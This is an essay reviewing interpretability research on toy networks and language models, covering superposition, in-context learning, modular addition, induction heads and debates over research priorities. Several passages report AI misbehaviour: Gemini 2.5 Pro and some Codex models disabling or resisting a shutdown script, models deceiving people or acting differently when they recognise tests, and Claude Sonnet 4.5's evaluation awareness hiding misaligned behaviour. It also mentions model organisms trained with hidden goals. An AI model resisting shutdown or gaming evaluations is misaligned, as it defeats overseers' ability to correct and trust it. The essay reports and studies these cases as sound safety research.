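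A bigger problem is that wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. The team argues that losses from width and depth should be roughly balanced in a well-proportioned model, but has no formula for the loss due to depth. Loss also falls as 1/*m* in an older theory, because parameters do the same task with independent noise that averages out. The team thinks this theory applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare.

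Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude that the measurements do not identify why a whole network's loss scales. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, provide more detailed predictions for such a test. In their toy model, the loss falls in inverse proportion to width only above a critical width. The loss also grows with roughly the square of the number of active features above that width, but only in proportion to the number below it.

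### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning is the clearest case of a good toy result that may not transfer. In the toy experiments, researchers train a transformer on regression problems. Each prompt lists pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) from a new random linear function and ends with an *x* whose *y* is missing. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence from three groups that such transformers learn to perform gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, while they process the prompt.

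It is easy to see how attention could do this. Start with a linear model whose weights are all zero, and take one gradient step of size η on the squared error over *N* examples. The model's prediction for a new *x* is now

(η/*N*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ · *x*)

Each example's answer is weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input with the new input. An attention head without the usual softmax can compute this kind of weighted sum, and von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make it do so.

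Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that pretrained language models do something similar. They reported that examples in a prompt change a model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with an untrained network, which cannot learn in context. On the measure based on attention outputs, the untrained network matched or beat the trained one on four of five datasets. On the sentiment dataset SST2, the untrained network scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05, where 1 would mean identical directions. A second measure, based on attention patterns, gave the hypothesis more support, with the trained model scoring higher on three of the five datasets.

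Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on earlier layers, but gradient descent updates a layer using errors passed back from later ones. A variant of gradient descent without this mismatch raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) reordered eight examples in a prompt for LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and its predictions changed. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Two common variants of gradient descent can depend on order, but reordering changed their predictions less than it changed LLaMA's.

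Their objection about sparsity is less convincing. The hand-built solution's key and query matrices are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's are much less sparse, but rotating the coordinates would fill in those zeros without changing the computation.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the idea closest to the toy experiments, that a language model contains a small implicit model and updates that. Shen and colleagues tested two possible locations for the implicit model, a single middle layer and a single deep layer, and neither behaved like in-context learning. They could not search every possible part of the network, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. The toy experiments show that a transformer can learn gradient descent when trained only on regression problems,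 but they don't show what it learns from ordinary text.

### Testing the mechanism in a language model

None of these studies changed the proposed mechanism inside a pretrained language model to see whether the phenomenon also changed. Each intervention below would involve either doing that or training new language models that differ only in the supposed cause.

| Proposed mechanism | Could the comparison easily have failed? | Intervention that would test it |
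|---|---|---|
| Helpful interference puts the months on a circle | No, the circle is already in the word counts | Train language models of several widths and see whether the circle fades as room increases |
| Overlapping features create interference weights | No, the team chose settings that gave the right plots | Remove suspected interference weights and see whether the loss stays the same or improves |
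| Overlaps make loss fall as 1/width | Yes, the exponent could have been quite different | Vary width at fixed depth, and superposition at fixed width |
| In-context learning is gradient descent | Yes, and several comparisons did fail | Locate the implicit model, edit its weights and check that predictions shift as a gradient step implies |

The experiment on interference weights may be the easiest to start. Olah and colleagues expect that researchers could measure how a small number of weights in a real model affect its loss, though doing so for every pair of features would take far too much compute.

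## Are toy models without a known counterpart in language models worth building?

Some toy models without a known counterpart have been worth building, but the case for building another is weaker than it was in 2023. Researchers first studied modular addition and induction heads in small networks, before they knew of any counterpart in large models, and later found related mechanisms there. Several of the researchers closest to that work now advise against doing more of it.

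### The critics

By September 2025, Neel Nanda no longer recommended interpreting networks trained on algorithmic tasks (small, exactly defined tasks such as modular addition), and he applied this view to his own best-known work. He thought the field had basically established that such networks can sometimes be understood. He was pessimistic that deeper findings would carry over to language models, because the networks are so artificial. He also thought researchers now had better things to study, since current models sometimes deceive people or behave differently when they recognise a test.

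Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar view that December. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers who want to explore without a fixed question to start in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that resembles important aspects of future AI systems and looks worthwhile from several points of view. The team left toy models off its list of such settings, along with tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small and constructed model organisms (models deliberately trained to have some property). The team thinks researchers using any of these can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise.

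The team still accepts that projects in these settings can be great if they have a convincing link to safety and an objective task to test the findings on. In one of its examples of a good test, researchers create a model organism by fine-tuning a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to discover it. The team mainly objects to open-ended exploration of toy models, where a researcher can't tell a general finding from a quirk of the model.

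The alternative is to study the newest models directly, starting with the simplest methods. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to prioritise finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, though some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted. The project needed neither a toy model nor access to Gemini's activations.

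The team credits several people with making these criticisms earlier, including Stephen Casper and two of Nanda's co-authors on the modular addition work, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt.

One reader commented on the DeepMind post that this kind of planning steers people away from important science, because nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's theories would be good for. The team partly agrees. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they expect researchers to do too much of it anyway because it is enjoyable. Past successes only partly settle the dispute, which is largely about what to work on next.

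### Modular addition in a toy network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

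The trained network represents each number *a* by cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. It uses only five values of *k*, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention and the neurons combine the two inputs into cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)), and the output layer gives each candidate answer *c* a score roughly proportional to

Σₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Every term equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.998. With five frequencies, no wrong answer scores that high on all of them.

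The evidence for this account is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. The neurons affect the output through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (ln 113 ≈ 4.73).

Knowing the algorithm also let them see what happened before the jump. They removed the five frequencies at different points in training. This began to hurt performance on the memorised pairs after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The network had been building the general algorithm gradually, and the jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

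Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models do much harder tasks, using more and larger circuits. Nanda and colleagues didn't test whether language models add in the same way.

### Addition in language models

Two years later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, hypothesized that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use the toy algorithm. They tested sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 77% to 98% accuracy.

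The models represent a number on what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number. Substituting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34. Substituting a nine-parameter helix fitted to those activations raised it by 7.21, so the helix kept most of the information GPT-J uses. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together at the last position, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

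The language models' periods follow the decimal system. In the toy network, the frequency *k* = 14 completes a turn every 8.07 numbers, which means nothing to a person. Ordinary addition also doesn't wrap around at 113, as the toy network's task does.

It is also unclear how closely the language models' calculation matches the toy network's. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step in GPT-J, and they say Nanda could not isolate it in the toy network either. They think language models may use other methods alongside this one. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

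Questions about months are closer to the toy task, because the calendar does wrap around. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and might be expected to rotate halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition problems, Llama gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. For questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activations still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month.

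The addition itself looks a lot like the toy algorithm. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's neurons together indicate the angle of the sum on that group's circle. Removing all 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. The model also uses these neurons for calculations with months, weekdays and hours.

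So Llama adds with angles on several circles at once, but not on the circle of months, which is the one that looks most like the toy network's circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that other models may work differently.

The shared periods would be weak evidence without these interventions. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same data. Yet a linear probe did no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

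In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard to the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. They asked whether they could decode a quantity, whether its values form a particular shape, whether that shape belongs to this quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests, a count they consider conservative because each test has its own threshold.

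The count is low, but the shapes do affect accuracy. Removing the directions that a shape occupies lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing all the directions that encode the quantity. In most cases, however, the shape came from a related quantity. For example, a circle found for the last digit of a product may come from the partial product that determines that digit.

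Modular addition is a partial success for toy models. It gave researchers a specific hypothesis that was roughly right about part of how language models add. They might have formed that hypothesis without the toy network, since the periods show up in a routine Fourier analysis of number embeddings, but both later studies of addition took their starting hypothesis from the toy network.

### Induction heads

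Induction heads transferred more directly. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". In the two-layer circuit that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates, a head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head in the next layer attends to the position with that information and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

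The toy model in this case was a much smaller language model without neurons. It was trained on the same task as the large models, and the circuit is useful for that task at both sizes because names and phrases recur in almost any text. Adding modulo 113, by contrast, is not the main task of any large language model. This difference may explain why the same kind of head was found in models with billions of parameters, while the addition algorithm carried over only in part. It also makes DeepMind's exclusion of tiny language models harder to defend than its exclusion of networks trained on invented tasks.

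Kantamneni and Tegmark summarise a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues as finding that induction heads are the main driver of in-context learning, which is a much stronger claim than that large models contain them. Copying explains how a model repeats a name, but if a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, the model can't copy the answer because it isn't in the prompt. To show that induction heads drive this kind of learning, researchers would have to remove them from large models and measure performance on such prompts.

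Both cases refute the strict form of the advice, but they are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. People remember these two because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the toy models that failed.

### Checking methods against a known answer

Researchers can still use toy models without a counterpart in language models to test whether a method works, because they can know the right answer. Multiplication modulo a prime is a recent example. Earlier work had found that networks trained on it spread their representations of numbers over all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of the wrong kind of Fourier transform.

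Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 7 = 3⁸ and 9 = 3², so 7 × 9 = 3¹⁰ = 63. Under a transform suited to multiplication, the representation uses only a few frequencies, and the network reduces multiplication to addition. The network had looked opaque under a standard analysis, and knowing the mathematics of the task made it possible to find out why.

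Researchers learn more from a failure like this than from a success, because a method that misses the answer in a tiny network is suspect everywhere, while a success may depend on something peculiar to the toy. Conjecture's success with artificial data, for example, did not settle whether its autoencoder worked on a language model. Open Philanthropy raised a related problem with benchmarks that build a known algorithm into a network. If each step of the algorithm has its own component, the benchmark cannot reward methods that separate several computations inside one component. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted designers to let training determine as much of the internal structure as possible.

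Model organisms now offer known answers in much larger models, but those answers are less complete. Researchers who implant a hidden goal know what it is, but not how the network computes with it, so small networks are still better for checking a step-by-step account of a computation. The test can also be too easy. The DeepMind team notes that the researchers looking for the hidden goal had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search.

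### Understanding a whole network

The modular addition study showed that people can reverse engineer a trained network almost completely. That was worth showing once, but reverse engineering another network of the same kind would add little. Open Philanthropy credited the study with giving a concrete example of what success looks like, but also worried about overfitting. That worry still applies to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which changed the operation but kept the one-layer transformer and even the modulus, 113.

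Researchers may even have overfitted to particular training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing these settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. One-layer networks without attention used far more frequencies (about half the modulus) than one-layer transformers did. The paper proposes that the different mechanisms implement a single abstract algorithm. Even so, a researcher who had studied only Nanda's network would have had a poor idea of how much the mechanisms vary.

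A complete explanation of one small network is also little evidence about whether people can explain a large one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles that mostly don't arise in modular addition, including self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher disables one. Much can remain unexplained even on an easy task, such as addition in Llama. With all the neurons in layer 18 except the 28 addition neurons switched off, accuracy was 86%, compared with 95% for the intact model. Feucht and colleagues think they are probably missing some neurons with longer periods, and they did not study how Llama turns 14 into February.

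The better argument for new examples is that a different kind of example, such as the finite automata on Open Philanthropy's list, could teach researchers something that another arithmetic network would not. Open Philanthropy also wanted to use fully understood networks to test whether understanding a network in more detail allows shorter formal proofs about what it will do. That question is worth studying even if the network doesn't resemble a language model.

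### Traits that models do not have yet

If toy models must reproduce something already observed, researchers can't use them to study problems before they appear, which is a drawback for a field concerned with future AI. For example, according to the DeepMind team, people theorised for years about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but nobody observed it before 2025 beyond minor cases.

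Once it did appear, researchers handled it without a toy model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. (The direction might itself have caused some of that behaviour, a possibility the DeepMind team considers unlikely but worth checking.)

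The DeepMind team usually recommends waiting when the available test cases are poor. Its example is models that reason in lists of numbers instead of readable text. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively now. A toy version built today would mostly test its designer's guesses about how those models will work.

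Waiting is reasonable if the trait first appears in a mild form that leaves time to study it, but bad if the first clear case is already dangerous. Researchers can also train the trait into an existing language model, which the DeepMind team welcomes for specific properties, including evaluation awareness. Only the trait is artificial in such a model, so this seems a better use of effort than building a tiny network in most cases.

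Tiny networks make more sense for researchers who expect future AI to work very differently from language models, since today's large models might then be poor guides too. The DeepMind team replies that it is hard to predict what will transfer, and suggests prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.
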